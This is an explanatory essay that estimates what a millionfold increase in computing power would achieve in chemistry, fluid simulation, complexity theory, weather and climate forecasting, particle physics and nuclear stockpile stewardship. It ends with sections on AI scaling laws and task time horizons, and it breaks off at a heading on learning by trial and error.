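Chemists have several quantum-mechanical methods for calculating how a molecule's electrons behave. Density functional theory, the usual choice for large systems, works with the overall density of the electrons. The computation it requires grows roughly as N³, where N is the size of the system. A group that can now treat 1,000 atoms could treat 100,000 with a millionfold increase in computing power, enough for a large protein and the water around it. But the theory approximates how electrons influence each other, and a faster computer would not reduce the resulting errors.

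Coupled-cluster theory treats this influence more accurately. In the version that chemists trust most for ordinary molecules, computing time grows as N⁷, so a computer a million times faster would raise a limit of 20 atoms to about 140. That is enough for most conventional drugs, which have fewer than 100 atoms, but not for proteins, which have thousands.

An exact calculation for a molecule has to include every way of distributing its electrons over the orbitals, the states that single electrons can occupy. There are about 34 billion ways to place 20 electrons in 20 orbitals, and 24 quadrillion ways to place 30 in 30, which is about 700,000 times as many. A computer a million times faster could therefore handle only about ten more electrons. Benzene, a molecule of 12 atoms, has 30 outer electrons, and 30 orbitals is the smallest sensible set for them. An accurate answer would need several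 times as many orbitals.

These limits matter less to a group that wants to study more molecules instead of larger ones. Screening time grows in proportion to the number of candidates, so the group could use the same method to test a million compounds for every one it tests now. This would greatly improve the search if the method is accurate enough to pick out the right compounds.

### Turbulent air

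The equations for the flow of air and water have been known since the nineteenth century. Researchers trust them so much that a direct simulation, which leaves nothing out, is essentially equivalent to an experiment, according to *Computers and turbulence* (2019). Direct simulation is difficult because it must cover swirls of a wide range of sizes. Large swirls break up into smaller ones until friction stops them, and the grid must be fine enough to capture the smallest.

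The Reynolds number measures this range. It rises with the size and speed of the flow and falls as the fluid gets more viscous. The computing power needed for a direct simulation grows as about the cube of the Reynolds number, according to *Direct numerical simulation of water-ethanol flows in a T-mixer* (2016), so a millionfold increase in computing power would raise the Reynolds number within reach a hundredfold. *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation* (Yang and Griffin, 2020) derives a power of 2.91 for air flowing along a flat plate, which would make the increase 115-fold.

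It is uncertain whether that is enough for a whole airliner. Spalart, at Boeing, estimated in *Strategies for turbulence modelling and simulations* (2000) that the simulation would need 10¹⁶ grid points and about 50 million time steps. Assuming that computing power would grow fivefold every five years, he expected the first such simulation around 2080. In *Reflections on RANS Modeling* (2012), he kept the date but put the grid for a Boeing wing at 10²⁰ points. He also warned that direct simulation might never reach full-size aircraft if computers stopped improving at their old rate. Undated course slides from KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, suggest 10¹⁷ points and the year 2055, with a question mark.

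The largest flow simulations now use about 10¹⁴ grid points. *Simulating many-engine spacecraft* (2025) describes an increase from about 10¹² to 10¹⁴ points to resolve the exhaust of rocket engines. A finer grid also needs shorter time steps, so the computation required grows roughly as the 4/3 power of the number of points. A millionfold increase in computing power would therefore allow about 30,000 times as many points, or 3 × 10¹⁸. This is 300 times the estimate Spalart made in 2000 but only a thirtieth of the one he made in 2012.

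Spalart's assumptions from 2000 imply that a direct simulation of an airliner would take about 10²⁶ FLOP. Training Grok 4 took about five times that, so the number of operations is already within reach. But a direct simulation generally needs higher-precision numbers than AI training does, and it has to keep the whole grid in memory. At five 8-byte values per point, 10¹⁶ points would fill the memory of about 5 million H100s. The time steps must also run in sequence. If each took a second, 50 million of them would take 19 months, and adding more chips would help only if it shortened each step.

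Engineers can usually manage with less. In large-eddy simulation, the computer calculates the large swirls and estimates the effect of the small ones with a formula. The kind that needs the least computation also approximates the thin layer of air next to the surface. Yang and Griffin found that the computation required for this kind grows only as the 1.14 power of the Reynolds number, so a computer a million times faster could simulate flows with a Reynolds number about 180,000 times higher, far beyond what any aircraft needs.

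In 2000 Spalart expected large-eddy simulation of an airliner by about 2045. *Large eddy simulation of aircraft at affordable cost* (Goc, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation of a realistic aircraft model that took less than a day, and credits better grids, numerical methods and formulas. Schuster and Malik show a NASA simulation of this kind at a Reynolds number of 30 million, while Spalart had assumed 70 million for an airliner's wing. Engineers can use this approximation decades before the exact calculation, though they still have to test its formulas against measurements.

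Research into turbulence itself may need far less than a millionfold increase. According to *Computers and turbulence*, researchers need to simulate channel flow at Reynolds numbers only up to about twice that of the largest simulation at the time. This takes roughly ten times as much computation, and a group had already started. Spalart likewise thought that researchers insisted too much on simulating full-size conditions, when they could study smaller flows and extrapolate.

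### P, NP and questions no computer can answer

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the time needed to solve them grows with their size in the worst case. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of their size n, such as n² or n⁷. The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, whether or not it can find one. For example, anyone can add up the length of a proposed round trip through 50 towns and see whether it is under 1,000 kilometres, but finding such a trip may be much harder.

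Most checkable goals amount to problems in NP, including the search for a formal proof of limited length. If P and NP were the same, computers could solve all these problems in a time that grows only as a power of their size. Most experts doubt that P and NP are the same, but nobody has proved that they differ. The hardest problems in NP, including the round trip, are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all the others.

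If P and NP differ, any fixed increase in speed will let a computer solve only slightly larger worst cases of these problems. For example, if a computer searched for proofs by trying every string of symbols from an alphabet of 100, a millionfold increase in speed would let it search for proofs only three symbols longer in the same time.

Some problems can't be solved by any computer, however fast. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Nor can any program decide the truth of every statement about whole numbers. Even unlimited computing power would therefore not produce a perfect bug finder or a machine that settles all of mathematics. But these results apply only to a single method that must handle every case. Programmers and mathematicians often prove that a particular program stops or settle a particular statement,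 so these results rule out few of the goals people pursue.

### Why hard problems are often easy in practice

The worst case can be a very poor guide to the cases people care about. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* describes an instance of an NP-complete problem that researchers solved in 2025. They found a walking tour of 178 days and proved that, given their table of walking times, no other order of the stops would save even a second. The number of possible tours is about 2 followed by 367,308 zeros.

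The page also quotes a newspaper's claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. That would be true only if the laptop checked every route. A laptop a million times faster, using the same method, could handle 26 cities in that time.

The researchers used one program to repeatedly improve a tour until it was extremely good, and another to look for a length that no tour can beat. The second program starts with an easier problem, in which half the salesman may take one road while the other half takes another. Linear programming, a standard method, can solve this quickly. The answer is too short for a real tour, so the program adds restrictions that rule out impossible fractions but no real tours. Each restriction can raise the minimum length, and when the minimum reaches the length of the best known tour, the researchers have proved that no tour is shorter.

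The team returned to the Korean problem after finding a better way to combine the two programs, and faster hardware was not the main reason for this success. An earlier, smaller tour of 57,912 stops in the Netherlands had taken the equivalent of 97 years on a single processor core, according to the University of Waterloo's *Slice of Korea tour*.

Solvers for logic problems have a similar record. They search for true-or-false values for many variables that satisfy a long list of conditions. Chip designers use them to check, for example, that two versions of a circuit always give the same output. Some of these problems have more than a million variables. The solver tries a value and works out what follows from it. When it reaches a contradiction, it records a rule that excludes the values that caused it. One rule can eliminate an enormous number of combinations.

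This works because circuits and schedules have structure. The same solvers can fail on randomly generated problems with fewer than a thousand variables. For industrial problems, nobody has a reliable rule for how much computation a problem needs, which would show how much a millionfold increase would help. It might make no difference to a problem that already takes seconds, while one that is just out of reach might need only a tenfold increase.

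Chemists also use the structure of a problem to reduce computation. Electrons at opposite ends of a large molecule barely affect each other, so a program can approximate or skip most distant pairs. For many molecules, the computing time for coupled-cluster calculations then grows nearly in proportion to the molecule's size, N, instead of N⁷, with a small loss of accuracy. This method works less well for some catalysts and superconductors, in which many electrons influence each other strongly.

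Learned heuristics, or rules of thumb that an AI system picks up from examples, can make extra computing power more useful. A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position. With a millionfold increase in computing power, a program that considers all of them can look only two or three moves further ahead. If a neural network narrows the choice to three promising moves, the same increase lets the program look 12 or 13 moves further. The network may discard the best move, so the search no longer guarantees the best result. This matters little when a solution can be checked and any solution that passes is acceptable.

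The table therefore overstates the computation that many practical problems require. But people made those problems solvable by finding structure in them, and a faster computer running the old method would have made almost no progress on the Korean tour.

### Where quantum computers would change the table

A quantum computer stores information in quantum states and can use interference between them to solve certain problems. It is a different kind of machine from an ordinary computer, so making ordinary computers a million times faster would not provide one.

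Chemistry and materials science stand to gain the most. A quantum computer can represent 30 interacting electrons without listing quadrillions of arrangements, and the computation needed to simulate how they change over time grows only as a power of the number of electrons. Chemists often first want to know a molecule's lowest-energy state, which can still be hard to find in the worst case, and the known methods need a reasonable starting guess. Even so, the most promising targets are the catalysts and superconductors that ordinary approximations describe poorly.

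With the best known conventional method, a millionfold increase in computing power would raise the factoring record from the 829 bits reached in 2020 to roughly 1,400 bits, still short of the 2,048-bit numbers that many encryption systems rely on. A large, reliable quantum computer could factor those numbers using a method Peter Shor published in 1994, in which the number of steps grows only as a power of the number of bits.

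Quantum computers offer a much smaller gain for searches without any known structure. A method that Lov Grover published in 1996 reduces 2ⁿ trials to about the square root of that number, so making a quantum computer a million times faster would increase the n it could handle by about 40, compared with 20 for an ordinary computer. Quantum operations are also much slower than ordinary ones once the machine corrects its errors, which could cancel the advantage for all but very long searches. Nobody knows a quantum method that solves NP-complete problems efficiently in general, and quantum computers cannot solve undecidable problems.

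Quantum computers are also poorly suited to simulating turbulence. Quantum mechanics is linear, but the equations of fluid flow are not, and translating them into a linear form can take a great deal of computation. A quantum computer might store a grid of 10²⁰ points in fewer than 100 quantum bits, but each measurement would reveal only a tiny part of it. The machine might still be useful for calculating a single number, such as the total drag, but recovering the whole flow would take too many measurements.

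## What did the last millionfold increase do for scientific computing?

Supercomputers have become a million times faster in less than 30 years. ASCI Red, which Intel built for the US Department of Energy, was the first computer to perform more than a trillion operations a second (one teraflop/s). *The ASCI Option Red Supercomputer* reports that Intel's engineers passed that mark in December 1996, using only part of the machine. In June 1997 ASCI Red took first place on the TOP500 list, which ranks the world's fastest computers twice a year, with 1.068 teraflop/s (TOP500, *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*). El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, reached 1.809 exaflop/s (TOP500, 2025), 1.7 million times ASCI Red's speed. A Chinese machine, LineShine, has since overtaken it with 2.198 exaflop/s and still led in November 2026 (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts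 at No. 1*, 2026). The record has doubled about every 17 months since 1997.

These speeds come from a benchmark in which the computer solves one very large system of linear equations, a task that suits large machines unusually well. HPE (2025), the company that built El Capitan, says a second benchmark, HPCG, measures the performance of scientific applications. El Capitan and LineShine both reach only about 1% of their first-benchmark speeds on HPCG. HPCG did not exist in 1997, so nobody knows exactly how much faster this kind of work has become.

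Memory has grown much less than speed. ASCI Red had 594 gigabytes, according to *The ASCI Option Red Supercomputer*, and El Capitan has a little over 5 petabytes, about 9,000 times as much. A simulation that keeps its whole grid in memory can therefore use only about 9,000 times as many points as in 1997, even though computing speed has grown a millionfold.

### What people expected

In December 2007, six months before the first computer reached a petaflop/s (a thousand teraflop/s), the church magazine The Real Truth published *Will Faster Supercomputers Help Solve World's Problems?*, which predicted that such machines would help stockbrokers foresee market swings better and let carmakers build fewer test vehicles. It quoted David Bader, the editor of the first book on petascale computing, who expected scientists to apply the machines to national and global priorities, including reducing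 dependence on fossil fuels, preventing the spread of disease, tracking severe weather and understanding the mechanisms of life. The article expected exascale computers, a thousand times faster again, in 2018. Frontier, the first to appear in the TOP500 ranking, arrived in 2022.

The predictions about simulation have held up best. Carmakers now try most design changes in simulated crashes before building a prototype, although regulators still crash real cars. Forecasts of hurricane tracks have become much more accurate. But fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and in 2020 a new virus spread around the world within months. There is also no good evidence that brokers can foresee market swings. Even if a faster computer found a pattern in share prices, the pattern would tend to disappear once enough investors traded on it.

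Bader said only that scientists would "address" these problems, and they did, so calling his prediction wrong would be unfair. But his list shows how easily a forecast about computers turns into a forecast about everything people might use them for.

### Five fields, measured

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tried to measure what faster computers had achieved. They collected records of performance and computing power in five fields and fitted the same kind of formula to each:

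performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

Here *b* is the gain from each tenfold increase in computing power. For chess, performance is measured in Elo points (the standard rating scale) and computing power in positions examined per second, and *a* is 1,078 and *b* is 242. A player rated 242 points above an opponent can expect to score about 80% against them. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. The formula gives it a rating of about 3,090, while Kasparov's was about 2,800.

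The chess records run from 1957 to 2019 and come from matches against people until 2006 and the computer world championship after that. For Go, Thompson and colleagues used games between programs and people since 1990 and worked out each program's rating from its opponent's strength and its handicap. The weather data come from the US weather agency, NOAA, whose computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. The agency's average error in predicting temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017.

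For proteins, they used scores from CASP, a contest in which researchers predict a protein's shape before seeing the measured one. A score of 100 means a perfect match. For oil, they used the share of BP's exploratory offshore wells that found oil or gas. Oil companies use supercomputers to turn echoes from underground rock into three-dimensional maps.

The table shows their results and extends each line by another factor of a million. "Variance explained" is the share of the differences in performance that the line accounts for.

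| Field | Data points | Gain per tenfold increase | Variance explained | Gain from a further millionfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo | 88% | 1,452 Elo |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo | 49% | 1,476 Elo |
| Temperature three days ahead | 22 | 0.33°F less error | 94% | 2°F less error |
| Protein structure | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 40 points |
| BP's offshore drilling | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% | 258 percentage points |

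For forecasts up to seven days ahead, the gain per tenfold increase was about the same, and computing power explained 73% to 94% of the variance.

In every field, each performance gain of the same size required multiplying the computing power. Users could afford this because chips kept getting cheaper. If they stopped getting cheaper, each such gain would cost ten times as much as the one before.

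### Where the lines must bend

None of these trends can continue through another millionfold increase in computing power without reaching a limit. BP's is the clearest case, because no company can strike oil in more than 100% of its wells. The estimate is odd even for the past. Thompson and colleagues found that with a fixed amount of computing power, BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year as the easy oil ran out. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold from 1999 to 2020. Over those 21 years, the formula implies a gain of 228 points from computing and a loss of 294 points from depletion. A success rate can't rise or fall by more than 100 points, so neither number means much by itself.

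The protein score cannot pass 100 either. The line already reaches about 89 at the largest amount of computation in the data, so two more tenfold increases would take it past 100. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides in chess leads to a draw. If so, even an infinitely fast opponent could not beat a program that never makes a losing mistake, and ratings would eventually level off.

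If the straight-line trend for weather continued, a millionfold increase in computing power would reduce the error in three-day temperature forecasts to 1°F, which is about the accuracy of the thermometers at American weather stations. Another thousandfold increase would reduce it to zero. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law, in which each tenfold increase removes about 8% of the remaining error. It fits the data almost as well, explaining 92% of the variance compared with 94% for the straight line, but it implies that a millionfold increase would reduce the error only to about 1.8°F. Halving the error would take a 300-millionfold increase. The past record cannot show which curve is right.

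### How much credit does the computer deserve?

Some of the data are thin. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers from the protein contest and found usable figures for computing power in only five cases. They had to estimate one of these, for DeepMind's first AlphaFold system, from a similar program's computation. For oil, they had planned to study four companies but dropped ExxonMobil and Total for lack of data, and Chevron because its recorded success rate often jumped between 0 and 100% from one year to the next. That left BP, whose results may reflect the geology of the places where it drilled.

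It is harder to show that computing power caused the gains in performance. Both rose for decades, and any two rising quantities will correlate even if neither affects the other. Economists usually look for something like a natural experiment to separate cause from correlation, but Thompson and colleagues relied on tests by the engineers. Before NOAA buys a faster computer, for example, it can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and see whether the forecast improves. The researchers also argued that organisations would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that made no difference. Thompson said in a Q&A with MIT News that NOAA's forecasts improved sharply when it installed a bigger machine.

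They also used a more conventional method to check whether jumps in computing power coincide with jumps in performance. The effect in Go remained strong, at 209 Elo per tenfold increase. In chess it fell to 93 Elo and explained only 3% of the variance. The effect on BP's drilling roughly halved, and among the weather forecasts only those for three days ahead still showed a statistically significant effect. This check is demanding, since programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine. Still, the results give much weaker support to the claim that computing power explains up to 94% of the improvement.

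The engineers' tests are good evidence that more computation helps, but they do not show how much of the past improvement it caused. Programs also got better while computers got faster, so fitting performance to computing power alone overstates the computer's contribution. For example, Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 personal computer, years before Deep Blue did so with far more computing power. Thompson told MIT News that users "must constantly redesign their algorithms" to exploit each new machine. The past gains therefore came from both faster computers and decades of work by people who learned to use them.

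### Why weather forecasts run out

Weather forecasters know how they would use more computing power. Their models divide the atmosphere into cells, and halving the width of the cells takes about eight times as much computation. The European forecasting centre reduced the width from 210 km in 1979 to 9 km in 2016. A common goal is a global model with cells 1 km wide, which would represent mountains much better and would need about 2,000 times as much computation, according to Thompson and colleagues. A millionfold increase would provide about 500 times what that model needs. Forecasters could use the extra computation to run the model 50 or 100 times from slightly different starting points, as they already do with coarser models, to see how uncertain the forecast is.

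Even this model could not predict next month's rain on a particular day, because the atmosphere is chaotic. Small errors in the starting data grow roughly exponentially. If an error of size e₀ doubles every *d* days, it reaches a size E that makes the forecast useless after

T = d × log₂(E / e₀) days.

If forecast errors double every 1.5 days, starting data that are ten times as accurate extend the forecast by five days. Data a million times as accurate would extend it by only 30 days. The forecast's range grows with the logarithm of the data's precision. The five fields above show the same pattern, but here the physical cause is known.

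The real limit may be even stricter. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small swirls of air grow faster than errors in large ones and then spread to the large ones. Suppose an error takes one day to spread from the smallest swirls a forecaster can measure to swirls twice as large. If the same step takes half a day for swirls half that size and a quarter of a day for the next size down, measuring ever smaller swirls extends the forecast by ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … days, which never exceeds one day. In that case, even perfect computers and almost perfect measurements could not extend the forecast beyond a fixed limit.

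The usual estimate of this limit is two weeks. It goes back to a 1966 study by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model doubled every five days. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) reports that Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this estimate with modern models and found that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

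Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. They used GraphCast, a model that learned from past weather data, to look for starting conditions that would have produced better forecasts. They ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, calculated how each starting value had contributed to the error, adjusted the values slightly and repeated the process. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every forecast. In a set of 61 forecasts, which they optimised over 32 days, useful skill lasted 27.5 days.

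The method requires data on the future weather, so nobody can use it to make a real forecast. Vonich and Hakim claimed only that such starting conditions exist, which they took as a sign that the atmosphere is predictable for longer than two weeks. The adjustments might instead compensate for flaws in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

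Vonich and Hakim's later work makes their 30-day result look weaker. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they kept the original starting conditions and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each ten-day period. This reduced the error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got from adjusting the starting conditions. Letting the model change from day to day reduced the error by 87%. A model with enough freedom to adjust may simply fit one particular stretch of weather, and they now say they are less certain that the 30-day result reveals anything about the atmosphere.

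Such models are also poor tools for testing the two-week limit if they lack the process behind it, the rapid growth of small errors that Lorenz described. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AI weather models do lack this growth, and traced the problem to training data that leave out small and fast motions. The version of Pangu-Weather that predicts in 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but showed no such growth. The version with one-hour steps came much closer to the expected growth, but its forecasts were useful for only two days. Vonich and Hakim's best reply is that they compared their forecasts with the real weather, so small motions may matter less to large weather systems than Lorenz thought.

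For now, two weeks is the safer assumption. Even if Vonich and Hakim are right, longer forecasts would depend mainly on finding better starting conditions. Each of their 32-day optimisations took about four hours on a single chip, so computing power did not limit them. Forecasters can use extra computation to combine observations more skilfully, but they still need instruments to measure the air over the oceans.

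### Climate sensitivity

Chaos is less of a problem for climate projections, because they concern averages over decades and not the weather on a given day. Yet one of the most important numbers in climate science hardly became more certain for decades. That number is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 1979 a committee under Charney estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5°C. The committee took results of about 2°C and about 4°C from two groups of modellers and added half a degree on either side. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave the same range.

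The IPCC finally narrowed its likely range to 2.5 to 4°C in 2021. By then the fastest computers were more than a billion times faster than in 1979, but the newest generation of climate models gave values from 1.8 to 5.6°C, a wider range than the generation before. The IPCC relied mainly on other evidence, including satellite measurements of clouds, the warming since the nineteenth century and traces of ancient climates. Computers still helped, since scientists used detailed simulations of small areas to interpret the cloud measurements.

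Clouds are the main reason for the disagreement. Low clouds over the ocean reflect a lot of sunlight, and the models differ on how many will remain as the planet warms. The air movements that form these clouds can be less than 100 metres across, while cells in a typical global climate model are about 100 km wide. Modellers therefore estimate the clouds with simplified formulas. Much of the extra computing power went into longer runs and into adding oceans, ice, vegetation and chemistry, which made the models more complete but didn't solve the problem of representing clouds.

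A further millionfold increase might do more for estimates of climate sensitivity than the last one did. Halving the width of a climate model's grid cells takes eight times the computation, so a millionfold increase would shrink them from 100 km to 1 km. Modellers could then simulate thunderstorms directly, although they would still need formulas for low clouds. Another thousandfold increase would shrink the cells to 100 metres. Computation limits this field, but the amount needed is so large that observations have produced results sooner.

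### The mass of the proton

Particle physicists have gained much more from faster computers. Quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the strong force, describes how quarks form protons, neutrons and related particles. Physicists have had its equations since 1973, but nobody can solve them by hand for a proton at rest. In 1974 Kenneth Wilson proposed putting the theory on a grid, or lattice, of points in space and time. A computer generates many random configurations of the quark and force fields on this lattice, with the more probable ones appearing more often, and averages the results.

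Halving the distance between lattice points takes at least 16 times as many operations because the lattice has four dimensions, and usually more because the calculation also takes longer to settle. For years physicists saved computation by ignoring the pairs of quarks that appear and vanish inside a proton, which left errors of around 10% that they could not reliably reduce.

In 2008 a European collaboration published a calculation that included these pairs and controlled all the main sources of error. The collaboration used the measured masses of three particles to set the theory's free parameters, then calculated the masses of the others. For the proton and neutron, it got 936 million electronvolts (the unit physicists use for such masses), with an uncertainty of about 4%. The measured value is 939. In 2015 many of the same researchers calculated why the neutron is 0.14% heavier than the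 proton.

The most recent success concerns the muon, a heavy relative of the electron that behaves like a tiny magnet. Quarks contribute slightly to the magnet's strength. Theorists used to estimate this contribution from particle collision data, but the predicted strength disagreed with the measured one, so many physicists suspected an undiscovered particle. In 2025 an international group of theorists switched to lattice calculations for the largest part of the contribution, and the disagreement disappeared. The predicted strength has an uncertainty of about half a part per million, roughly four times that of the measurement. Physicists still don't know why the lattice results differ from most of the older collision data.

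This field was well suited to faster computers. Its equations are known exactly and contain only a few free parameters. Physicists can reduce the error from the lattice by calculating on finer lattices and extrapolating to zero spacing. They can reduce the random error by averaging more configurations, and a millionfold increase in the number of configurations makes this error a thousand times smaller. Better algorithms also contributed heavily, as in chess. Around 2001 specialists feared that calculations with realistically light quarks would stay out of reach for many years, but new methods then greatly reduced the computation required.

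Faster computers help little with some other questions in the same theory. To predict how matter behaves in the core of a neutron star, physicists would have to average positive and negative contributions that almost cancel. Because of this cancellation, the number of configurations they need grows exponentially with the size of the system, so a millionfold increase in computing power would let them study only a slightly larger system.

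### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The US government paid for ASCI Red because it had stopped testing nuclear weapons but still wanted to know whether its ageing ones would work. It carried out its last full test in 1992, after more than a thousand since 1945. The Department of Energy needed far more computing power than any existing machine could supply, according to *The ASCI Option Red Supercomputer*, so it started a programme that aimed for 100 teraflop/s within about a decade. The government now uses El Capitan to assess its weapons without testing them.

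The programme has worked by its own standards. The heads of the weapons laboratories assess the stockpile every year, and so far they have not concluded that they need to resume full tests. This is probably the best example of simulation replacing an experiment on a large scale. But outsiders cannot easily verify its success, because much of the evidence is secret and nobody has exploded a weapon to check.

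The simulations also depend on the experiments they replaced. Weapons scientists test their programs against measurements from the old explosions and adjust uncertain parts of the physics until the results agree. They also collect new data by firing lasers at small targets, taking X-ray images of imploding metal and compressing plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. They can be fairly confident about a weapon that closely resembles those in past tests, but they would have much less data for checking calculations about a very different design.

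Lawrence Livermore's own fusion experiments show how wrong such calculations can be. The laboratory's National Ignition Facility, which opened in 2009, fires 192 laser beams at a capsule of hydrogen to make it release more energy than the beams deliver. Simulations had suggested this would work by about 2012, but the first attempts fell far short. The laboratory succeeded in December 2022, after a decade of experiments in which its scientists found flaws in the capsules and asymmetries in the implosions that the original calculations had not accounted for.

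## How much more capable does AI become with more computing power?

Faster computers improved chess programs and weather forecasts by a fairly constant amount for each tenfold increase in speed. AI developers have found similar curves relating computation to performance in their own systems, and use them to decide how large to make the next one. They can use extra computation to train a model to predict text, to train it further by trial and error, or to run the finished model for longer on each task, and each of these uses has its own curve.

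### A formula for prediction errors

A language model first learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to about 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to their losses. Researchers call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after a larger model that the team then built:

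L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text, because text is never perfectly predictable. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, which shrinks as the model and its training text grow.

The DeepMind team's published numbers were slightly wrong. For *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) read the results of 240 training runs off a graph and refitted the formula. The DeepMind team's program had stopped before it found the best fit, because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The team had also reported margins of error so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

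Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. With the best choice, the reducible loss falls as the budget raised to the power −αβ/(α + β). For a millionfold increase in training compute, the two sets of numbers give:

| | 2022 estimate | 2024 re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that always remains (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| αβ/(α + β) | 0.155 | 0.178 |
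| Growth in parameters | about 550 times | about 1,200 times |
| Growth in training text | about 1,800 times | about 840 times |
| Fall in reducible loss | 8.5-fold | 11.7-fold |

A millionfold increase would therefore remove about 90% of the loss that computation can remove, provided developers could find that much text.

Another millionfold increase in computing power would lower the loss only slightly in absolute terms. If a developer used as much computation as Grok 4's training took entirely on predicting text, the loss would be 1.86 on the 2024 numbers. With a million times less computation it would be 2.37, and with a million times more it would be 1.82. The typical probability given to the correct token would rise from 9% to 15.5% over the first millionfold increase, then only to 16% over the second. The second increase would lower the loss by less than a tenth as much as the first,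 but both would remove the same share of the remaining reducible loss. How much AI would improve depends largely on which of these measures is closer to what people want from it.

Applying the formula to a run of 5 × 10³² FLOP also means extrapolating about ten orders of magnitude beyond the largest run in the 2022 experiments. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the team's advice on how to divide computation between parameters and text, but that advice doesn't depend on the exact value of E. The two estimates of E differ by 0.12, more than twice the reducible loss left at Grok 4's scale. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that even the starting values for the usual fitting procedure are rules of thumb.

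### From better predictions to longer tasks

Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, because it averages over every token and most tokens are routine. A model might predict nearly every word of a proof but miss the one step that makes it work, and learning that step would hardly change the average. The loss can also fall because the model has memorised more facts that don't help with science, such as football results.

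Small improvements in accuracy matter more when a task has many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes *n* steps with probability pⁿ. The longest task it completes half the time has ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps, which is about 69 at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, even though the model could handle tasks ten times as long. Real systems can do better than this because they can correct some mistakes, or worse because they tend to repeat others.

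METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examined how much of this growth depended on computation. It compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. Across about four orders of magnitude of training compute, the time horizon grew roughly as a power of compute. A single exponent for both families explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for the larger Llama models being trained on too little text for their size.

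The exponent can be estimated from the growth rates. A doubling every seven months is a factor of 3.3 a year. OpenAI's research and training computation grew at nearly the same rate, and Whitfill and colleagues put the gain from better algorithms at about 3.5 times a year. If both contributed equally per order of magnitude, the exponent is

log 3.3 / (log 3.3 + log 3.5) ≈ 0.49.

With unchanged algorithms, a millionfold increase in training compute would make the time horizon about 800 times as long. A model that now manages one-hour tasks would manage 800-hour tasks, equal to about five months of full-time work.

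That is a large gain, but the evidence for it is limited. The largest models in the comparison fell somewhat below the line, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider their test decisive. They also assume in their model that computation, rather than researchers' work, limits the discovery of better algorithms. The tasks were in software, where a computer can usually check whether the result works.

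### What the last millionfold bought

A training run a millionth the size of Grok 4's would take 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is between the roughly 3 × 10²⁰ used to train BERT-Large, which Google released in 2018, and the roughly 2 × 10²¹ used to train GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019. BERT-Large filled in missing words, and researchers had to train it separately for each job, such as sorting film reviews. GPT-2 wrote fluent paragraphs but often contradicted itself within a page and could not do arithmetic reliably. Grok 4, released in July 2025, could write working programs, search the web and answer graduate-level questions in physics and chemistry.

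Few people who used GPT-2 would have called this a small improvement, so the share of reducible loss removed seems a better guide than the absolute fall in loss. But algorithms also improved. If they became three times as efficient every year, they contributed another factor of about a thousand, and effective compute grew roughly a billionfold. A millionfold increase in computing power with today's algorithms would provide only six of those nine orders of magnitude.

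Developers also increased the training text from about ten billion tokens to more than ten trillion, and spending on a training run from tens of thousands of dollars to hundreds of millions. They hired people to write and grade answers, and connected models to search engines and other programs. Running GPT-2's training program on a million times the hardware in 2019 would have produced a much better model than GPT-2, but probably not one as capable as Grok 4.

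### Learning by trial and error

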